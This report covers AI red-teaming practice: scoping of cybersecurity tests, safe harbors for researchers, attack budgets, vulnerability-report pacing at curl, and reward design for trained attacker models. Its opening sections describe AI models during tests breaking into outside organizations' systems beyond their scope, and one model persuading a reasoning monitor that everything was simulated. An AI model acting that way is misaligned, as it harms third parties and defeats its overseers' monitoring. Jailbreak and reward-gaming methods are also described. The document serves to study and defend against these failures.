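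The early version of Opus 4.6 did try to stop after it accidentally made its target unreachable, but the command that was supposed to end the task didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into a system that belonged to someone else. Anthropic later tested a working exit in replays of the internal research model's run, telling the model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In one set of replays, the model always quit within four turns of learning that its original target was down. In replays that began later in the run, as the model was weighing whether its surroundings were real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. Stop conditions may therefore work best when agents learn about them before they start looking for another target.

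Without that exit, the research model seems to have stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic replayed the model from the point where it had recognized a real company and backed off, it backed off again within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. It notified Irregular and the three affected organizations on July 27. The two organizations it was able to reach had not detected the intrusions on their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, lists the terms on which Anthropic has since resumed tests by outside partners. The terms apply to partners who test unreleased models with weakened safeguards against hacking.

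These partners must normally run the tests in a sealed environment, or sandbox, that connects only to the model, and check that it is sealed before each evaluation. They first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and confirm that the task can be solved. Every prompt must state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access can turn out to be false, as it did at Irregular. A monitor that has been given the scope must also follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes outside the scope.

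Some tests require internet access. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In such a test, the environment does not keep the model away from outsiders, so protecting them depends on the model's compliance and on somebody stopping it in time. Anthropic now works with partners before testing to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

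Monitoring has weaknesses too. When Anthropic tried several monitors on the transcripts of the incidents, one that relied on the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, but Anthropic had built them in response to these incidents, so their success is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one.

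OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Irregular says it has fixed the known problems. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on November 2, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, and now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

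Tighter scopes can make a test less informative. Developers weaken a model's safeguards in these tests to learn what it could do for a determined intruder, and an intruder wouldn't instruct it to stay off the internet. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Adding similar instructions to a test might protect outsiders but make the model look less capable than it would be in an intruder's hands. Sealing the test environment has less effect on what the model tries to do, so it seems the better first protection when the test doesn't need internet access.

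### Independent testers and the safe-harbor proposal

A company that writes the scope can also use it to keep outsiders from looking for embarrassing faults. Terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tests them may lose her account or face legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that these risks deter good-faith research, and that companies' own access programs are no substitute because the companies choose who takes part. The fear of losing an account had some basis, since in January 2024 the researcher Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen reported that the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended Southen's account while he was testing whether its model reproduced images from films.

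Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue researchers who work in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Because a company might reject its critics, Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, and giving people who lose their accounts a transparent way to appeal.

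Companies do have reasons for their restrictions. A researcher and a fraudster can send the same prompt, and if claiming to do research were enough to avoid a ban, fraudsters would claim it too. The fraud teacher in the first example got her e-mail with a similar story. Approval by an independent body would partly solve this, because the company could check a researcher's status without relying on what she wrote in the prompt. Such approval would be less reassuring for models with weakened safeguards, which Anthropic gives to selected partners because its released versions block work such as writing malware. The incidents at Irregular show that even professional testers can harm outsiders with such models.

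A safe harbor also binds only the company that grants it. Google could promise not to suspend or sue Trajectory Labs for testing Gemini, but it couldn't give permission to probe Epoch AI's website. The proposal therefore makes most sense for attacks on a model's own behavior, such as the fake bank e-mail, which require no access to anyone else's systems. Testers of agents that can act on the internet need consent from the owner of every system the agents are meant to attack.

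The proposal has advanced mainly through voluntary measures, which don't oblige developers to protect independent testers. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks, and attributed the main obstacles to companies' control over their platforms. Longpre and colleagues renewed their call for safe harbors in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a safe-harbor statement for AI research that companies can adopt.

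Outsiders who get access may still have to work within a narrow scope. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and took no payment from OpenAI. Their inquiry focused mostly on July 7 to 13 and did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. The warning signs of late May fell outside that period, and the public knows about them chiefly from OpenAI. METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators.

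## Limits on how many attacks are made, reported and reused

A red team can stay within its scope and still send a maintainer more reports than she can read. An attack budget can separately cap attempts against the model, reports sent to the people who repair it, and rounds of testing and patching against one set of attacks. The company from the fraud example might allow 10,000 attempts a night against a test copy of its chatbot, pass 20 reports a week to its engineers, and replace its test prompts after five rounds. It could change any of these limits without changing the others. The number of attacks used in training is a separate quantity that matters mainly for overfitting.

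### Attempts against the model

Suppose each attempt to get the fake bank e-mail succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. Independent probabilities multiply, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 7.7% in eight tries and 63% in 100. A red team that stops after eight tries will see no success about 92% of the time and may report that the chatbot resists the attack, even though a fraudster who tries 100 times will probably get his e-mail.

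A few failed attacks rule out very little. If eight attempts in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. A red team needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works 1% of the time.

The sensible number of tries depends on how many a real attacker can make. If the company blocks an account after eight suspicious requests, *k* = 8 describes one account fairly well, but not a fraudster who opens another account the next day. Attempts against a private test copy use little more than computing time, so there is seldom a good reason to cap them tightly. The case for a cap is much stronger when the attempts reach somebody else's system, as they did at Epoch AI.

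More attempts also give the judge more chances to record a false success. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, 100 failed attempts at a goal have a 63% chance of producing at least one recorded success. Someone should check any attempt marked as successful before counting it.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. It overestimates when goals differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on one goal in ten and no chance on the other nine. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each goal the red team will have succeeded on about 10% of the goals, not 63%. The formula underestimates when attackers learn from failure. If a fraudster's chance of success rises by one percentage point after each failure, from 1% on his first try to 8% on his eighth, he has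 a 31% chance of succeeding within eight tries, about four times what the formula gives for a constant 1%.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports a prompt injection test, built by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within 100. The formula for independent attempts, each with a 4.7% chance of success, predicts 38% within ten and more than 99% within 100. The measured rates rise more slowly, as expected if some targets are much harder than others. Even so, anyone who read only the figure for one attempt would badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

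An attacker without any skill can succeed by trying many times. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues randomly scrambled the spelling and capital letters of harmful requests and sent new versions until one got through. With up to 10,000 versions of each request, they succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. The success rate followed a power law, a smooth curve that climbs much more slowly than the formula would predict but keeps climbing for a long time.

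Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the curve in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. But a collection of requests includes some with an extremely low chance of success per attempt, and these keep producing new successes long after the easy requests have succeeded. The formula therefore describes repeated random attempts at one request reasonably well, but is wrong when applied to the average success rate across many requests.

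A red team with a limited budget can use this regularity to predict results beyond its own cap. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, even when it is tiny, and studies how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. The researchers could predict model behavior across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Such a forecast assumes that later queries resemble the earlier ones, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a new trick. A developer who caps a test should at least state the cap and publish the success rate at several values of *k*.

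### Reports to the people who repair

Someone has to read every report, which isn't true of failed attempts. Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software is the best-documented attempt to match the number of reports to what their recipients can handle. The table gives Anthropic's counts for May, from a chart described in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and for November, from Anthropic's dashboard.

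| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by about three. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. The share of reports with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, partly because there had been more time to patch the older flaws.

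Anthropic's policy sets no quota, but it commits Anthropic to contacting a project's maintainers and trying to agree on a sustainable pace before sending them a large volume of findings. Anthropic also tries to send critical and high-severity flaws first. It is hard to tell from the counts how much the agreed pace limits reporting, because Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human review before each report. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review, up from 1,259 in May. This difference overstates the backlog, since the confirmed findings include duplicates and already known flaws.

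According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three of the dashboard's totals, including the number of reports, were lower in November than in October because Anthropic had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The dashboard also doesn't match Anthropic's published ledger of individual findings. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, compared with 629 on the dashboard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

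Sending the worst flaws first also requires knowing which flaws are worst. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity compared ratings for the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%. When nearly every finding is rated urgent, the ratings are little help in deciding which to send first. VulnCheck, which made the comparison, sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check the comparison against the public ledger.

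### Flaws that cannot wait

Flaws that someone is already exploiting are exempt from the agreed pace. In these cases, Anthropic aims for a patch or other protection within seven days, and may allow seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for more time. Credible evidence of exploitation overrides the maintainer's view of how serious the flaw is.

The exemption exists because pacing depends on nobody hostile finding the flaw while it waits. Once an intruder is using the flaw, further delay only helps him. But the exemption can take effect late, because a competent intruder may use a flaw for months before anybody notices, and until then it stays in the ordinary queue.

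Critics of pacing object that others can still exploit flaws that haven't been reported. The formula for repeated attempts gives a rough idea of this risk. Suppose an outsider has a 2% chance each month of finding a particular flaw, or 5.9% over three months. If that held for each of the 827 serious flaws that Anthropic had confirmed but not yet reported as of May, outsiders would find about 49 of them by August. The 2% is invented, and nobody has published a reliable figure for how often intruders find the same flaws.

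The true figure appears to be rising. In the ledger, Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load-balancing program HAProxy, says in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that secrecy is pointless for flaws found with widely available tools, because someone else can publish them the next day. In a post quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic also reports a higher rate of rediscovery and says it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months.

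But users stay exposed until the maintainer writes a patch and they install it, so withholding a report harms them only if the maintainer would otherwise have fixed the flaw sooner. When a maintainer already has 40 confirmed flaws to fix, reporting another makes little difference to users' safety this month unless it is worse than some of the others, in which case she needs to know immediately. The objection is therefore strong against a quota that holds back reports in order of arrival, but weaker if the quota lets reports of serious flaws through first.

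curl, the data-transfer project that stopped taking reports for July, provides an example. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project had brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one report. The flaw was only the third since 2021 that curl had rated high or worse, and it arrived among 21 lesser ones. A monthly quota of ten reports, filled in order of arrival, could easily have left it waiting.

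From January 1, 2027, shorter deadlines will work against the slower pace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic, which currently gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, will give them 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, plans to reach 30 days by January 2028. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a small project patching one flaw at a time could finish six within the old deadline but only two within the new one.

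The deadline starts when a flaw is reported, so an agreement on pace would let Anthropic hold back the third flaw until the project has patched one of the others. Without such an agreement, shorter deadlines mean maintainers must do more work in less time. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted by ITPro, expects policies like Project Zero's to make maintainers burn out and give up. OpenAI instead leaves deadlines open by default in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), on the grounds that more numerous and more complex flaws may need longer collaboration. Open deadlines are easier on maintainers but give slow vendors little reason to hurry.

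### curl's bug bounty and what followed

curl used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. During 2025, it filled up with reports that language models had written and nobody had checked, describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that hadn't happened. In January 2026, seven reports came in within sixteen hours, as ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* recounts. None turned out to be a vulnerability.

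Stenberg had already tried several ways to discourage junk reports, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little, but he eventually ended the bounty.

The junk reports then disappeared, but ending the payments probably wasn't the main reason. Stenberg mostly credits better tools, and maintainers of many other projects saw the same change. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described a confirmed vulnerability, about the same share as before the flood. Many of the others described real but harmless bugs.

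Good reports were harder to handle than bad ones. An experienced maintainer can dismiss a report about an invented function fairly quickly, but Stenberg wrote in his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that a report takes hours to days of work, and that better reports take longer. In mid-October, curl received about ten reports a day, he wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at two hours each, that is 20 hours of work a day.

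The curl project also can't ignore the reports. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring them would betray curl's users, since the flaws are real whoever finds them. Dismissing all the minor flaws wouldn't work either, because if curl refuses to register a real vulnerability in the public catalog of known flaws, the person who found it can appeal and have another body register it.

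During its month-long pause in July, curl accepted no reports except from customers who paid for support. The maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to work they had neglected, according to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). Only one reporter seems to have ignored the pause. The organization that oversees the catalog warned curl that it had to answer reports of some critical flaws within 72 hours, but none came up. Stenberg would be surprised if the pause had given intruders an advantage, though he admitted in August that nobody knew yet.

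Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* records seven reports to curl in the first week after the pause, so there was no rush of stored-up reports to undo the benefit. One of the seven was a confirmed vulnerability of low severity. Two months later the volume was higher than ever. The pause gave the maintainers a rest, but there is no sign that it reduced their later work.

Since October 26, curl has handled reports of minor security flaws in public. Only flaws of high or critical severity stay private, and more than 90% of past submissions fell below that level. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) concedes that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws. But anyone can now help assess and fix them, so the core maintainers have fewer reports to handle alone, even though the change doesn't limit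 how many arrive.

A few days later, curl joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends projects findings straight from the models, without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) explains that projects opt in and can pause the reports or leave. Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. Professional testers checked 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical, and rejected only one as invalid, although 11 more were duplicates or already known.

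The service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single e-mail on November 5. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs. The change suggested in the last report would have introduced the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something worth fixing, but only 11% were vulnerabilities, which is below curl's average for the year. Part of the difference is because the maintainers have begun to require more before they class a bug as a vulnerability.

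Stenberg entered the 45 reports into curl's public tracker over several days to make them easier on his colleagues. An agreed pace would have spread the reports out for him. curl had asked for the scan, so Anthropic broke no promise, but a pause button is a crude way to control a service that can deliver 45 reports at once. A cap of, say, five open reports per project would suit a small team better. curl already limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time.

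### Rounds of testing against one attack set

A company that attacks its own chatbot can run the same attacks again after every repair. It should do this to check that old faults haven't returned, but the attacks become less useful for measuring safety each time, even if nobody trains the chatbot on them.

Suppose the company has 400 test attacks and tries 50 versions of the chatbot's standing instructions, each of which would let through 20% of such attacks in the long run. With 400 attacks, the measured rate has a standard error of 2 points, so some versions will look better by luck. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the 50 measured rates will average about 15.5%. The company chooses that version and announces an improvement of about 4.5 points, although the version's true rate is still 20%.

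The error can become much larger when each test depends on the results of earlier ones. For example, the company might keep every small change that seemed to help, combine them, and test again. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. If someone chooses all *k* questions before testing them on *n* examples, the largest error grows roughly in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*). If the questions depend on exact answers to earlier ones, it can grow in proportion to √(*k* / *n*). For 50 questions and 400 attacks, these worst-case errors are about 10 and 35 percentage points, ignoring constants.

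Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They created records with 10,000 attributes each and labeled them at random, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new records. A simulated analyst selected attributes that happened to match the labels in both the training data and a separate holdout set, then built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier scored about 63% on the holdout set and 50% on fresh data.

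They also proposed a remedy called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. It compares the scores on the training data and the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. After a fixed number of such differences, the analyst needs a new holdout set. In the experiment with random labels, the classifier built with Thresholdout no longer appeared to beat chance.

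*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for machine-learning competitions. Competitors submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard, so they can gradually fit their entries to the hidden test data. The method shows a new, rounded score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise, the competitor sees the old score. The possible error in the best score then grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of entries, so even thousands of entries add limited error.

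A company could use the same rule for its chatbot. Suppose the best attack success rate so far is 20% and the margin is 5 points. If a new patch brings the rate down to 17%, the engineers still see 20%. If it brings the rate down to 13%, they see 15%. The rule keeps them from accumulating dozens of lucky improvements of a point or two. The company would have to have someone outside the repair team run the tests, because the rule does nothing if the engineers can see the real scores.

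In its current form, though, the Ladder is dangerous for safety work because it reports only improvements. If a patch raises the attack success rate from 20% to 40%, the engineers still see 20%. A company might then release the broken patch, whereas a competitor loses nothing by not knowing how bad a failed entry was. The Ladder would need an additional alarm for large setbacks, and each alarm would reveal a little more about the test set.

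The bigger obstacle is that engineers usually need more than a score to repair a failure. They have to read the attack and the chatbot's reply, and they can learn more about the test set from one transcript than from many rounded scores. The methods' guarantees cover only the limited answers they give out, not transcripts. Once an engineer has read an attack, it belongs with the repair material, and its later success rate shows whether the repair worked for that attack and perhaps for very similar attacks.

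The mathematical guarantee also holds only if future cases come from the same source as the test cases. New pictures or medical records may meet this condition, but a fraudster looks for attacks the company didn't test. A developer using Thresholdout could correctly find that a chatbot resists 98% of attacks of the kind in the test set, and the next attacker could still quickly succeed with a new strategy. Limits on reuse protect the measurement from the developer's own choices, but they don't make the test attacks more like real ones.

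Evidence from image classification suggests that reusing a test set does less damage in practice than the worst case allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of pictures that researchers had used for years. Classifiers scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one. But the classifiers that had done best on the old pictures generally did best on the new ones too, and the researchers attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder pictures rather than to repeated testing. These results are only partly reassuring for red teams. ImageNet has tens of thousands of test pictures, and few people designed a classifier around particular ones, whereas a safety engineer may have a few hundred attacks and write a filter for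 the specific one that succeeded.

A modest version of these ideas needs no special algorithm. The company could split its attacks into a group that engineers may read, a group that produces only a rounded score after each round, and a sealed group for use just before release. After, say, five rounds, the engineers may read the scored group and train on it, so that those failures can eventually be repaired, and the red team replaces it with new attacks. Splitting the attacks makes each estimate less precise. With 200 sealed attacks and a success rate of 10%, the standard error is about 2 points, which is too large to tell 10% from 8%. The red team also has to keep inventing attacks that differ from the old ones, because a new group made by rewording the previous one would be nearly as unreliable a test as the group it replaced.

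## How trained attackers are rewarded

The simplest way to train an attacker model is to give it a reward of 1 when the judge records a success and 0 otherwise. This reward ignores whether an attack is new, makes sense, or exposes a fixable fault. Attackers learn to exploit each of these gaps. Researchers have added constraints to the reward in response, but attackers have found ways around most of them.

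### Why paying only for success narrows the attacks

Attackers often train by group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attacks with each other. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same goal. If *rᵢ* is the reward for attack *i*, *m* the group's average reward and *σ* its standard deviation, the attack's training score is

*sᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *m*) / *σ*.

Training then makes attacks with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, roughly in proportion to the score.

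Suppose the attacker writes 16 messages asking for the fake bank e-mail, and four of them succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If three of the successful messages use a story about teaching pensioners and the fourth uses one about writing a novel, training reinforces the teacher story three times as much as the novelist story. The next group of messages will probably contain more teacher stories, and therefore more successful ones.

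Failures can cancel this effect. If nine of the 12 failures had also used the teacher story, the story would have worked three times in 12, the same rate as the group as a whole, and the pushes up and down would have been equal. A framing takes over only if it succeeds more often than the alternatives, but the advantage can be small because training applies it again in every round. Once all 16 attacks in a group succeed, every score is zero, so nothing pushes the attacker to look for a different weakness.

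### Tava's experiments

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce the loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported in their co-training experiment. In three runs that rewarded only success, the attacks kept just 61% to 63% of their original diversity after 24 updates to the attacker. Over the same period, the share of goals on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

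Tava's November 2026 follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looks for the cause. In each iteration, an attacker based on the open model Qwen2.5-14B wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful goals. A judge model marked each attack as a success or failure, and the attacker updated once. The experiment had three arms of 24 iterations each. The defender, a small Microsoft model, also trained after every second iteration in the co-trained arm but never changed in the frozen arm. The half-rate arm matched the co-trained arm but halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls the size of its updates.

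To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other goals and converted each attack into a single embedding of the whole message's meaning. Diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal, divided by the same average before training. The table's success rates come from these attacks, all run against the untrained defender.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
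|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with diversity below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that succeeded at iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded at iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

By iteration 12, attacks against the frozen defender had lost half their diversity, while the drop under co-training was small enough to be due to chance. By iteration 24, diversity was almost the same in both arms. Training the defender delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but did not prevent it.

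It isn't clear why it caused a delay. Defender updates don't seem to have spoiled the tricks that had just worked. In all three arms, attacks that resembled the previous round's successes were 13 to 14 points more likely to succeed than other attacks, and this advantage was about the same just after a defender update as between updates. Each update lasted only about 12 training steps, so longer defender training might have had a different effect.

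The half-rate arm kept more diversity partly because its attacker had learned less. When Tava compared the arms at points where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, diversity averaged 0.93 under co-training, 0.75 at the half rate and 0.68 against the frozen defender. These averages come from very few iterations.

In the last four iterations of the co-trained arm, 83% to 88% of training attacks began with the same four words, even though they pursued 96 different goals. Attacks with the most common opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than the rest. From the first iteration, successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general, so an attacker that learned from its successes was learning from a narrower set.

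Tava checked other explanations for the loss of diversity. Each update used at most 512 randomly chosen attacks, but these were as varied as the rest. Attack length explained part of the loss, because the attacks grew from an average of 221 characters to between 311 and 418, and the embeddings of longer attacks tended to be closer together. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, final diversity was higher, at 0.68 in the co-trained arm, 0.57 in the frozen arm and 0.84 in the half-rate arm.

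The main limitation is that all three arms used the same reward, for success only, so the study can't show that a different reward would have kept the attacks diverse. Tava concludes that the narrowing appears to begin between the judge's verdict and the attacker's next attacks, and proposes adding a diversity term to the reward as a direct test.

Each arm also ran only once. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings until the first defender update, after iteration 2, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16 by then. At iteration 12, though, the frozen arm's diversity was well below that of all four of Tava's runs with a normal learning rate and a trained defender, which ranged from 0.70 to 0.89. The delay is probably real, but its length is uncertain. The results after iteration 12 are exploratory because Tava decided to continue after seeing the earlier ones. Nobody checked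 the judge's verdicts by hand, so the popular opening may have worked on the judge rather than on the defender.

### Keeping attacks readable and on topic

A common constraint keeps the attacker close to its base model, the model it was before training. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, give the usual formula. The attacker maximizes

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *λ* · *D*(*π* ‖ *π*₀),

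where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the judge's score for attack *x* and reply *y*, *π* is the trained attacker and *π*₀ is the base model. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*π*(*x*) / *π*₀(*x*)) over the attacks that the attacker writes. It is zero if training has changed nothing and grows as the attacker favors messages that the base model would rarely write. The weight *λ* sets the price of drifting.

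The penalty's main use is to prevent gibberish. Safety classifiers train on ordinary language and can give nonsense a moderate harm score, such as 0.2 or 0.3 out of 1. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) found that attackers trained without any constraint learned to earn these scores with nonsense and produced no successful attacks.

The penalty does much less to prevent repetition. Suppose the base model tells the teacher story in one attack out of 100, and the trained attacker tells it every time but otherwise writes as before. *D* is then log 100, or about 4.6. With *λ* at 0.005, the weight in Tava's experiments, the penalty for the switch is 0.023. The switch therefore increases the attacker's net reward whenever the story raises its chance of success by more than 2.3 percentage points, and the most common opening in Tava's runs had an advantage of at least 5 points.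 The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales the rewards. A much larger *λ* would prevent this repetition, but it would also keep the attacker close to the base model, and only about 4% of Tava's test attacks worked before training.

Kwon and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fluency check. It finds the *k* tokens (words or pieces of words) in an attack that the base model considers least likely, averages the logarithms of their probabilities, and sets the reward to zero if the average is below a threshold. Any attack above the threshold keeps its full reward, however unusual it is. With their own training method, the number of distinct successful attacks rose from 20 with the base-model constraint to 108 with the check. A similar threshold on the probability of the whole message produced 78, because it penalized long messages and rare words such as names. If *k* is large, an attack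 containing a little nonsense might still pass the check, since ordinary words would raise the average.

A readable attack can also wander off its goal. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, used a reward that multiplies the harm in a reply by its relevance:

½ · *a* · (*κ* + *δ*).

A judge model rates how well the final reply matches the original goal (*a*), how far it complies with a harmful request (*κ*) and how detailed it is (*δ*), each from 0 to 1. Suppose the attacker's goal is to get the fake bank e-mail, but it persuades the chatbot to write a long article about bank fraud instead. The article might score 1 for detail and 0.4 for compliance but only 0.1 for relevance. Because the formula multiplies by relevance, the attacker would earn 0.07. If the formula added relevance instead, the attacker could earn a fairly high reward by eliciting long articles like this one.

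Such a formula is only as good as the ratings it uses. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a group at NVIDIA first used simple automatic detectors as the judge. The malware detector only checked whether a reply contained code, since no program can reliably tell whether code is malicious. The attacker learned to ask for a "script for security purposes", which usually produced some code and earned the full reward. Some attackers also learned to copy the example attack from their instructions.

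The researchers then switched to a judge model with a scoring guide for each goal and found no significant cases of this kind of gaming. The scores still depended heavily on the goals and how success was measured. On the training goals, the best attacker (by validation score) had a success rate of 85% according to a judge model, up from 34% before training. On goals outside the training set, where the automatic detectors determined success, the rate rose only from 21% to 29%. Those goals were different and probably harder, so the smaller gain doesn't show whether the attacker had learned to game the judge.

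### Paying for variety

Suppose a diversity reward gives the novelist attack in the group of 16 an extra 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Its training score rises from +1.73 to +2.44, and the score of each successful teacher attack falls to +1.44. The novelist attack now has the highest individual score, but the three successful teacher attacks still have a larger combined score of +4.32.

The bonus would have to be about 1.33 for the two stories to receive equal pushes. But if failed attacks could also earn that bonus, a new attack that failed would earn 1.33, more than the 1 earned by a familiar attack that succeeded. The attacker could then get the most reward by continually writing new messages that don't work.

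Song and colleagues use a gate that gives the diversity bonus only to attacks above a minimum level of effectiveness. To test the gate, they lowered the threshold to zero and ran five attacks on each of 30 harmful goals. Diversity rose from 0.259 to 0.321, but the share of first attempts that succeeded fell from 66.7% to 41.3%, so measuring diversity alone would have made the less effective version look better.

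The other difficulty is deciding what counts as different. Wang and colleagues describe two usual measures. The first compares short runs of words and lowers the reward when an attack shares many of them with earlier attacks. If *φ*(*x*) is the embedding of attack *x*, the embedding measure instead pays

−Σ cos(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x*′)),

where the sum runs over earlier attacks *x*′ and the cosine is close to 1 when two messages have similar meanings.

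An attacker can get around the word measure by paraphrasing. In Tava's experiment, the average difference in three-word phrases hardly changed during training, even as embedding diversity fell by almost half in two of the arms. A bonus based on three-word phrases would have stayed at its full value while one opening became dominant.

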